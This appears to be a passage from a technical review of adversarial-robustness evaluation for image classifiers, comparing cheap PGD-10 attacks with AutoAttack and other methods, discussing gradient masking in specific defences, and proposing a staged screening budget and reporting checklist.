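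Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the loss around individual images and found surfaces with many local maxima. They then attacked CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit, using 1,000 test images:

| Training | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
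| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training, all images | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

PGD-10 ranks logit squeezing first, although the strongest attack leaves it with almost no robustness. Part of the drop in accuracy from ten steps to 400 comes from the limited reach of ten steps, not from masking. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, but this wider box is 32/255 across, which helps to explain why even the adversarially trained networks lose more than half their measured accuracy. Restarts separate the cases better, since going from one start to 100 removes three quarters of the remaining accuracy with logit squeezing but only about an eighth with full adversarial training.

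On MNIST, the attack could find adversarial examples for some images only from a lucky starting point. With 10,000 starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 39.0% to 5.0% for logit squeezing and from 92.7% to 88.0% for adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack aimed at a random target class, a network released by Kannan and colleagues dropped from 31.8% accuracy under ten steps to 3.6% under the strongest attack. An adversarially trained network dropped from 25.5% to 16.3%, so the ranking of the two networks reversed again.

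Mosbach and colleagues do not dismiss adversarial logit pairing altogether. In the table, it is still 3.4 points more accurate than adversarial training on half the images, though they could not tell whether the extra accuracy came from real robustness or from further distortion of the loss.

### Gradient terms that cancel

The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so its gradient has two terms, one for each score. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which the two terms point in opposite directions and the larger one sends the attack the wrong way.

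Their illustration has a single input value, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Suppose moving right lowers the correct class's score at a rate of 3 and the wrong class's score at a rate of 1. The margin loss then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right, but the correct class is still ahead when the input reaches +2. Moving left raises both scores at first, but the wrong class eventually overtakes the correct one. The attack would have succeeded if it had tried only to raise the wrong class's score.

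The margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues exploits this. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it follows only one of the two terms, alternating between them with each restart. For the other 80, it follows the full margin loss. The PGD column below is for cross-entropy with 100 steps and five starts.

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
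| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

The first three defences use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues suspect is a common cause. Smoothing trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike, which shrinks the gradients of their scores and lets the correct class's term dominate. To test this, they added heavy smoothing of 0.5 to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, while under margin decomposition it fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. Without adversarial training, the same smoothing raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0%.

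Milder smoothing seems safer. Pang and colleagues found that smoothing of up to 0.4 widened the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack by at most half a point.

Sensible adversarial training stops its training attack once the loss reaches a threshold, much like the early-stopped attacks in the previous section. Ma and colleagues think such thresholds can have a similar effect to smoothing, but they did not test this separately.

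### Reweighted training images

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify each training image. After 30 epochs of standard adversarial training, it gives more weight to images that take fewer steps. Its designers reasoned that a growing majority of well-protected images would otherwise outweigh the few vulnerable ones. Compared with standard adversarial training, GAIRAT led to more errors on attacked training images and fewer on attacked test images, which its designers interpreted as a reduction in robust overfitting.

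Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network on CIFAR-10 and changed one detail of the attack, multiplying the scores by 10 before computing the cross-entropy.

| Attack at ε = 0.031 | Standard training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 1 start | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| 20 steps, 1 start, scores × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
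| 40 steps, 5 starts | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| 40 steps, 5 starts, scores × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT leads by 7 points under the ordinary 20-step attack but trails by almost 3 points when each network is tested with the attack that lowers its accuracy most. The figures without scaling come from the original publications, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but the 10-point fall from scaling is too large to ignore. More steps would not have revealed the problem, since even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

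The scaling here goes in the opposite direction from the one that helped with Atzmon and colleagues' network. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by the positive number 1 − p_y leaves its sign unchanged and shows why the scale matters. For scores multiplied by α, the attack follows the sign of

$$-\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} w_i \nabla_x z_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

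When α = 1, two wrong classes with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. When α = 10, the higher-scoring class gets more than 0.9999, so the attack concentrates on one wrong class, as it does with the margin loss. Hitaj and colleagues attribute their result to stronger gradients, but the change in weights seems a likelier explanation because the sign function discards the gradient's size. Increasing α weakened the attack on the standard network, probably because more gradients rounded to zero.

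Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their retrained network. A version of GAIRAT trained with additional data had a published AutoAttack accuracy of 59%, so the weakness may be less severe in some versions than in others. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested scaling factors from 0.1 to 100 and found that accuracy tends to fall as the factor rises, both for GAIRAT and for MAIL, another method that reweights images.

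### The defences that fell furthest in 2020

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points from the published figure for 13 of 49 deterministic models, and by more than 30 points for 8 of those 13. The table lists these eight, all but the first of which are CIFAR-10 models. The PGD figures come from Croce and Hein, who attacked the cross-entropy loss using 100 steps of size ε/4 and five starts.

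| What the defence changes | Published | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps internal features through a kernel (MNIST) | 64.25% | 20.27% | 0.00% |
| Attacks the labels as well as the images in training | 66.9% | 69.10% | 26.93% |
| Keeps only the k largest values in a layer | 52.4% | 36.03% | 18.50% |
| Trains an ensemble for diverse predictions, with adversarial training | 34.0% | 5.96% | 1.02% |
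| Trains on adversarially interpolated images and labels | 68.7% | 71.42% | 36.45% |
| Separates the classes in the hidden layers | 32.32% | 13.79% | 0.28% |
| Replaces the cross-entropy loss in training | 31.4% | 85.73% | 0.00% |
| Trains an ensemble for diverse predictions | 30.4% | 0.24% | 0.00% |

All eight models add an unusual component, replace the training loss or alter the labels, so none uses plain adversarial training. The two ensembles show little gradient masking, however. A properly run PGD attack nearly breaks them, so their published robustness figures were too high mainly because the original tests were weak.

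Comparing Croce and Hein's PGD and AutoAttack results directly gives a better count of models that resist PGD without being robust. Of the 43 models trained for a per-pixel limit, 11 scored more than 10 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Ten of these are among the 13 above, and the eleventh is Atzmon and colleagues' network. A ten-step attack would probably have overestimated the robustness of all 11 too, since shortening an attack rarely makes it stronger.

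### Does selection favour masked models?

Choosing the highest PGD-10 accuracy tends to favour models with large gaps, as the previous section showed. Uesato and colleagues make a similar argument about true robustness. They define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the difference between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured by that attack. Researchers who keep the best-scoring methods will keep some that increase only obscurity, even if nobody intends to cheat.

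Among the 17 defences that Ma and colleagues tested, adversarial interpolation ranks first under PGD but fifteenth under AutoAttack. Choosing it instead of the best model would lose 26 points of AutoAttack accuracy, compared with regrets of at most about 2 points in the previous section's examples. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* also supports the argument, suggesting that designers of earlier methods tended to aim at robustness against PGD because AutoAttack was relatively new. Its own method aims at robustness against AutoAttack, so the same argument would apply to AutoAttack's blind spots.

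The evidence suggests that the resistance ordinary adversarial training gives against PGD is mostly real. Uesato and colleagues checked whether a network trained this way had learned to mask its gradients, and found an accuracy of 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images resisted PGD but not SPSA. They call this "far from conclusive", and SPSA could well miss the same adversarial examples as PGD, but later, stronger attacks give similar results. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the ten defences with the highest AutoAttack accuracy are all variants of adversarial training, and PGD overstated their accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.9 points. Two masked defences outscore them under PGD, but if those two are left out, PGD and AutoAttack rank the same defence first.

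The risk of selecting a model that only masks its gradients therefore depends on which models the researcher is comparing. Checkpoints from one run of multi-step adversarial training differ only in their weights, and there is little sign that masking develops during such a run. Single-step training is riskier because it can cause catastrophic overfitting, although PGD-10 usually detects that. A search over new losses, labels or layers is the riskiest because it offers the most chances to select a model that masks its gradients.

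### Warning signs and what they miss

**Accuracy above chance at a very large perturbation limit proves that the attack is failing.** At ε = 128/255, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give that grey image a single class, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. At 255/255, the attack can replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be zero, and any higher measurement also proves that the attack is failing. The tester also has to enlarge the step size, because ten steps of 2/255 can move each pixel by at most 20/255, far less than either limit.

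This test misses masking that affects only small perturbation boxes. Ma and colleagues ran PGD at 255/255 on the four masked defences in their table above, and the attack succeeded on every image.

**A black-box attack that beats a white-box one** is a sign that a model resists ten steps without being robust, because knowing the weights should not make an attack weaker. AutoAttack's reliability flag is based on this sign. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. They also recommend transfer attacks, which create adversarial images on a similar substitute network and so don't need the defended network's gradients.

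Croce and Hein's results show how this sign and a change of loss work on different models. All the PGD runs below have 100 steps and five starts:

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 40.28% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Replaced training loss | 85.73% | 0.54% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Only the k largest values | 36.03% | 35.53% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
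| Sensible adversarial training | 58.24% | 55.90% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 45.82% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Square Attack beat PGD on 8 of the 11 models where PGD and AutoAttack results differed greatly. SPSA, another black-box attack, did not beat PGD on feature scattering or adversarial interpolation, but Square Attack did. SPSA fails there because it estimates the gradient of a misleading loss. When Ma and colleagues replaced that loss with their two-stage loss, SPSA's success rate on adversarial interpolation rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

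Randomised models can resist black-box attacks even when their gradients are useful to an attacker. One randomised ensemble that Croce and Hein tested kept 78.61% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack, but 48.81% under Auto-PGD with averaged gradients.

A gradient-free attack can also beat PGD on a sound model. Square Attack beat PGD on all nine of Croce and Hein's MNIST models, including one with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, where PGD had overstated robust accuracy by less than 2 points. In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, SPSA beat PGD-10 even on fully adversarially trained networks, by 11.8% to 16.0%, but a 400-step attack beat SPSA, which shows that ten steps were too few for the larger perturbation limit.

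**Large gains from restarts.** If 100 starts find many more errors than one, the loss surface is probably rugged, as with logit squeezing, because different starting points lead to similar results on a smooth surface. Restarts don't reveal defects that mislead the attack from every starting point. Against adversarial interpolation, a single short run left 72.48% accuracy and 100 starts of 400 steps left 70.70%, while margin decomposition left only 45.07%.

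**Large gains from another loss.** Attacks using different losses should find roughly the same errors, so a big difference means at least one loss is misleading the attack. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on five of the 11 models and by less than 5 points on the other six. Those six include the defence that keeps only the k largest values, because its output changes in jumps whichever loss the attack uses.

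Three of the 11 models, including sensible adversarial training, showed neither of the signs in the last table. Square Attack did not beat PGD on them, and the margin loss barely helped. Targeted Auto-PGD exposed the weakness of all three, reducing the accuracy of sensible adversarial training to 35.93%. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item.

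### A 2026 defence built on oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes a network whose internal features are coupled oscillators. Each oscillator is a point on a circle, and neighbouring oscillators pull one another into alignment over a few rounds of updates. This is meant to bring features disturbed by an attack back into line with the rest. The network trains without adversarial examples, first learning to predict one altered view of an image from another and then learning to classify. Because the oscillators start in random positions, the tests average gradients over several starts.

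On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| PGD-10 | 79.80% |
| PGD-20 | 77.90% |
| PGD-50 | 76.51% |
| PGD-100 | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised models | 76.63% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD-100 images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack does worse than the attacks that use gradients. Both observations suggest that the gradients are informative.

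Both observations are weaker evidence than they seem. More steps also lowered accuracy on logit squeezing, which was not robust at all, so a steady decline shows only that the gradients contain some information. Accuracy here also keeps falling for an unusually large number of steps. It drops 3.7 points between 10 and 100 steps, whereas Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost only 1.3 points between 10 and 1,000. Square Attack can be expected to do poorly against a randomised model whether or not the model is robust.

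Two variants of the network provide stronger support. Removing the randomness left robust accuracy at 76.81%, so random starts do not explain the result. When each oscillator moved in four dimensions instead of two, AutoAttack cut accuracy from 92.06% to 0.03%, which shows that gradients can pass through this kind of network and be used to find adversarial examples.

The transfer result is the main reason for doubt. Images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 70.59%, about 6 points lower than under AutoAttack, so the white-box attacks missed some adversarial examples. The study acknowledges this and says that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

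The transfer attack also weakens the case for the predictive pretraining. Pretraining raised the oscillator network's accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack (from 64.98% to 76.63%), but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack (from 67.05% to 70.59%), so some of the larger gain may be masking. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models also omits the targeted runs, which exposed the three masked models that the other signs missed. Running the full AutoAttack on the variant without randomness would be a more demanding test.

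## How should a cheap evaluation be set up so that its choices hold?

PGD-10 can put good models in the wrong order and can overrate a model that masks its gradients. A researcher should therefore use it to shorten a list of candidates and leave the final choice to stronger attacks. She can do this in four stages:

1. During training, she runs PGD-10 on the same validation images after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint of each run. Fixed images make the scores comparable, and the attack is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times.
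2. She runs a stronger attack with a different loss on the few leading candidates. This can correct their order where their gaps to AutoAttack differ.
3. She runs the full AutoAttack once, on untouched test images, for the model she has chosen. This gives a figure that others can compare with published ones. If she dislikes the result and goes back for another candidate, the test images become validation images.
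4. If the model has an unusual component or training loss, she also designs an adaptive attack, because AutoAttack's errors may be much larger on such a model.

Brooks and colleagues follow a similar plan and test their final models with both AutoAttack and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. One model did well under Auto-PGD but had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. It would have passed a second stage that only improved the step size, so the second stage should also change the loss.

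### Getting more from the short attack

The best evidence on which loss to use comes from 100-step attacks. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) attacked 25 robust models, starting from the clean image and taking steps of ε/4. They compared attacks that use one loss throughout with attacks that switch losses halfway and continue from the image reached. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR beat every single-loss attack on all 25 models.

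For eight of the CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack results are available from Croce and Hein or from *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022). The table gives the gaps to those results in percentage points:

| Loss, 100 steps in total | Average gap | Smallest | Largest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.20 | 1.45 | 7.03 | 1.68 |
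| DLR | 1.95 | 0.85 | 4.30 | 1.26 |
| Margin loss | 1.56 | 0.76 | 3.34 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy, then margin loss | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The last column matters most for choosing between models, because a gap that is the same for every model cancels when they are compared. Switching from cross-entropy to the other loss cuts the variation to about a sixth. Much of the variation under cross-entropy comes from one network, a version of GAIRAT. It scores 4.6 points higher than Carmon and colleagues' network under cross-entropy, but the two are within 0.11 points of each other under AutoAttack.

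Using the margin loss alone is a less reliable improvement. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average across the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, but on two of them it was weaker than cross-entropy, by 0.4 and 1.2 points. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss left accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than switching in the reverse order. Two separate 50-step runs, one for each loss, did almost as well as switching, leaving accuracy about 0.3 points higher on average. Adding a third loss barely strengthened the attack.

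None of these gains has been measured at ten steps. Antoniou and colleagues suspect that switching losses works less well when each stage is too short for its loss to level off. When Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, five steps of cross-entropy came within 0.7 points of the result from seven steps. Five steps of each loss might therefore work, but researchers should check this on their own models.

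Auto-PGD lowers accuracy much less than a change of loss does. With cross-entropy and 100 steps, it lowered accuracy on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks by 0.05 to 0.5 points compared with fixed steps, while switching to the margin loss halfway lowered it by 1 to 7 points. The shortest Auto-PGD run that Croce and Hein compared with ordinary PGD had 25 steps. In a ten-step run, their formula would put the first reviews of the step size after steps 3, 5 and 6. At ε = 8/255, the attack therefore couldn't use the customary step size of 2/255 until step 7, which leaves few steps for a local search. Without a test, there is no good reason to prefer Auto-PGD for ten-step runs.

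**Stopping at the first error** saves computation and can only lower the measured accuracy. On Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18, about 66% of the images were still classified correctly after the first step and 43% after the seventh. If the program removes misclassified images from the batch, ten steps take about five gradient passes per image on average. The researcher could use the saved computation to run ten more steps with the margin loss on the remaining 43%, starting from where cross-entropy left off. The total would be about 9.5 passes per image, slightly less than a standard PGD-10 run. The saving is smaller on a more robust network because more images stay in the batch. Doldo and colleagues measured how much computation stopping saves in very long runs, but not how many extra errors it catches in a ten-step run.

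**Fixed random starts** mainly make results repeatable. Liu and colleagues fix the random seeds of all their attacks for this reason, and Antoniou and colleagues start from the clean image for the same reason. Neither group measured whether using the same starts for every model improves a ranking. The benefit is probably small, because two networks can respond differently to the same noise, and the starting point has little effect on most adversarially trained networks.

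### Shortening the strong attack

Testing the finalists does not require the full AutoAttack. The table below shows the compute each attack uses on an image that survives the whole attack, and the last column compares the measured accuracy with AutoAttack's.

| Attack | Gradient iterations | Queries without gradients | Accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | 5,000 | – |
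| Liu and colleagues' ensemble | at most 1,000 | – | 0.01 to 0.46 points lower on 20 CIFAR-10 models |
| Targeted Auto-PGD alone | 900 | – | at most 0.24 points higher on ordinary CIFAR networks |
| Reduced AutoAttack in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* | 80, or 400 with nine targets | 5,000, if unchanged | about 0.5 points higher |
| Probability margin attack (PMA) | 100 | – | at most 0.4 points higher on 29 models |

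PMA offers the best balance of attack strength and computation for the second stage. Xie and colleagues split its 100 steps into two parts. The first 25 follow only one of the two terms of the probability margin, which gives the other 75 a better starting point for following the full margin. Within each part, the step size shrinks smoothly from 2ε towards zero. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose another attack that needs less computation. It ranks the target classes so that the computation does not grow with their number. They estimate that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as much computation as PGD-20, which agrees with its 1,900 gradient iterations against 20.

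*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shortens AutoAttack to 40 steps and three attacks, leaving out FAB, and runs it on a quarter of the test images. It argues that the resulting half-point overestimate of robust accuracy doesn't affect comparisons, because it uses the same shortened test for every model. That is true only if the test misses about the same share of errors on each model. Comparing models with PGD-10 requires the same assumption.

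These cuts also save less computation than they seem to. If the DLR runs keep all nine targets, an image that survives needs 400 gradient iterations and 5,000 Square Attack queries, or 5,800 individual passes through the network. The full AutoAttack needs 9,727, so using fewer steps and omitting FAB removes only 40% of the passes. Most of the rest come from Square Attack. Dropping it would save far more in the second stage, but it should stay in the final test, where it can expose misleading gradients.

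**Using fewer images** reduces computation proportionally. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy estimates by attacking five ImageNet models on the usual 5,000 images and on all 50,000 validation images. The results differed by 0.15 to 0.45 points, and the models stayed in the same order, although the last two were only 0.2 points apart. The error is larger with about 1,000 images, so a sample of that size can show large differences but not a half-point improvement. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images at several perturbation limits.

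**Automatically built ensembles** choose the attacks and their lengths by measurement. Liu and colleagues' method, AutoAE, begins with an empty ensemble. At each round it considers every candidate attack at several lengths and adds the one that maximises

$$\frac{\text{increase in the share of images broken}}{\text{number of steps added}}$$

The search stops when adding another attack doesn't help or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps. Each new attack tends to add less than the one before, because only images that the earlier attacks failed to break count toward its contribution. These diminishing returns guarantee that the ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible ensemble of the same length. The guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble.

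Liu and colleagues built their ensemble for per-pixel limits using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a network that ranked only 49th on the leaderboard, then applied it unchanged to stronger models. Its advantage over AutoAttack was 0.46 points on the GAIRAT model and at most 0.17 on the other 19 CIFAR-10 models. Across 45 models, including some with ℓ₂ limits, their ensembles gave a lower accuracy than the best known figure for 29 of them. However, the candidate attacks all use gradients, so the ensemble has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack.

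One reported result is not credible. An ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model reduced its measured accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general ensemble. The specific ensemble consists of 664 steps of familiar attacks, which normally agree to within a fraction of a percentage point on models like this one. A mistake, such as allowing perturbations larger than the limit, is more likely than the general ensemble having missed 20 points of errors.

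*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles in a similar way from attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image. A single run gives the accuracy at every perturbation limit, whereas PGD needs a new run for each one. The tester chooses a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. With ℓ₂ limits, the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 passes, on 12 of 13 models not used to build the ensemble. With per-pixel limits, the ensembles did so on up to 10 of 13. The paper scores attacks over a whole range of limits, so these counts do not show which attack gives the lower accuracy at 8/255.

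### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher has 20 trained candidates and 1,000 validation images. She runs PGD-10 with one start on all of them and a 100-step attack such as PMA on the best five:

| Test | Calculation | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 on 20 candidates | 20 × 1,000 × 10 | 200,000 |
| 100-step attack on five finalists | 5 × 1,000 × 100 | 500,000 |
| Both stages | | 700,000 |
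| For comparison: 100-step attack on all 20 | 20 × 1,000 × 100 | 2,000,000 |
| AutoAttack on the chosen model, 10,000 test images | 5,000 survivors × 1,900 | 9,500,000 |

The last row assumes that half the images survive. It leaves out the compute spent on images that AutoAttack breaks and on 25 million Square Attack queries, so the true total is higher. With only 20 candidates, running the 100-step attack on all of them takes much less compute than the final test, so a researcher who has enough compute for the final test may as well run the 100-step attack on every candidate. Screening with PGD-10 saves much more compute when there are hundreds of architectures, or 200 checkpoints from each run.

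Whether five finalists are enough depends on how much the gaps vary. Let g be the standard deviation of the gaps and e the standard error of the difference between two models' PGD-10 scores on the same images. If the errors are independent, a cautious rule is to keep every candidate whose score is within

$$2\sqrt{2g^2 + e^2}$$

of the leader's. The factor of 2 inside the root is there because both models' gaps vary. The factor outside sets the cut-off at two standard deviations.

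Suppose the 20 scores are evenly spaced, 0.3 points apart. With 1,000 images, e is about 0.9 points if two models disagree on 8% of them. The rule then gives:

| Standard deviation of gaps | Finalists, ignoring sampling error | Finalists, with sampling error | Passes for these finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 700,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1,200,000 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 2,000,000 |

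If the gaps vary by half a point, five finalists are enough to find the best model on these particular images. The researcher needs eight to allow for chance in which images were sampled. If the gaps vary by 2 points, PGD-10 eliminates no models, so she should skip it and use the stronger attack from the start.

Keeping more finalists makes her less likely to discard the best model, but she needs more images to choose among them more precisely. If she has validation images that the first stage did not use, she should test the finalists on those, because the leaders' scores on the original images are partly due to luck.

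### Measuring how much the gaps vary

To find g, the researcher can run both attacks on a few models from the same training family, meaning models that share a dataset, perturbation limit, architecture and training method. She subtracts one accuracy from the other for each model, and g is the standard deviation of these differences. Even within a family, g depends on which setting varies. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with a WRN-34-10, it was 0.34 points across five degrees of label smoothing and 0.72 points across three values of weight decay.

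This calibration needs more images than the screening itself. A 5-point gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points on 1,000 images, so gaps that are really equal could appear to vary by that much. On 10,000 images, the error is about 0.2 points. Having few models also limits the precision. With eight models and roughly normally distributed gaps, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from two thirds of the measured one to twice as large. She should therefore choose the number of finalists with a margin of safety.

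A calibration can fail badly outside its family. Among the eight CIFAR-10 networks that Antoniou and colleagues attacked, the seven other than GAIRAT have an average cross-entropy gap of 2.65 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Subtracting that average from GAIRAT's 66.67% gives a predicted accuracy of 64.0% under AutoAttack, but the actual accuracy is 59.64%, about six standard deviations lower. An evaluation therefore needs a new calibration when training uses a new loss, a new way of weighting the images, or an attack that stops early.

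It also helps to check whether an improvement under a low-compute attack also appears under a stronger one. When Hesse and colleagues compared their low-compute protocol of FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack, two of their set-ups improved robustness only under the low-compute protocol, although the differences were not statistically significant. Researchers should treat such improvements as unconfirmed.

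### When the defence is unusual

Calibration on ordinary networks does not apply to a model with a new kind of component. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes one such model, which takes an existing robust network and classifies each image by the distance between its features and a prototype for each class. The prototypes depend partly on the other images in the batch, which the model first labels with an ordinary classifier. A tiny change to an image can flip one of these provisional labels and change the prototypes abruptly, so the gradient at one step may be useless at the next.

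The study therefore uses an adaptive attack, which creates adversarial images on two smoother substitutes for the network and then tests those images on the real one. One substitute is the ordinary classifier, since the prototypes depend on its labels. The other replaces the provisional labels with probabilities, which change gradually. The study also runs Square Attack on the real network and reports the lowest accuracy from any attack. Images designed to fool the ordinary classifier defeated an early version of the network that relied only on prototypes from the batch, which showed that its apparent robustness was an artefact.

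The study reports that the final version gains 0.4 to 5.6 points over the original networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These gains are uncertain because the gradient attacks target the original networks directly but the modified ones only through substitutes. If the substitutes are imperfect, the attacks test the modified networks less severely.

### What to report

A reader can reproduce a PGD-10 figure only if the report states:

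- the dataset, the number of images, how the researcher chose them, and whether images misclassified before the attack count as errors;
- the type and size of the perturbation limit and the pixel scale it refers to;
- the loss, the step size, any momentum, and the step at which the loss changes, if it does;
- the starting point, the distribution of any random noise, the number of starts and the random seed;
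- whether an image counts as broken at the first error, after the last step or at the highest loss, and how the results of several starts combine;
- how the attack enforces the limit and the valid pixel range;
- the numerical precision, whether the network is in evaluation mode, and how the attack handles any randomness in the network;
- which checkpoint the figure describes, which images guided that choice, and how many candidates there were.

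The noise distribution is easy to overlook. When Antoniou and colleagues used restarts, for example, they moved every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, which puts the image at a corner of the box, instead of using the common uniform noise.

The perturbation limit needs similar care, because models may rank differently at different limits. When Scionis and colleagues varied the per-pixel limit for ten ImageNet models, every model moved at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. A researcher who expects attacks at other limits should test the shortlisted models at those limits too.

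A complete description can be as short as this: "PGD-10 with cross-entropy, ε = 8/255 per pixel on a 0–1 scale, steps of 2/255, one uniform random start with seed 0, projection and clipping after every step, success at the first error, single precision, evaluation mode, accuracy over all of 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images, best of 200 checkpoints on those same images." Readers can tell from the last clause that the reported accuracy is slightly too high even for this attack. Publishing the result for each image would also let others compare a new model with this one on the same images.
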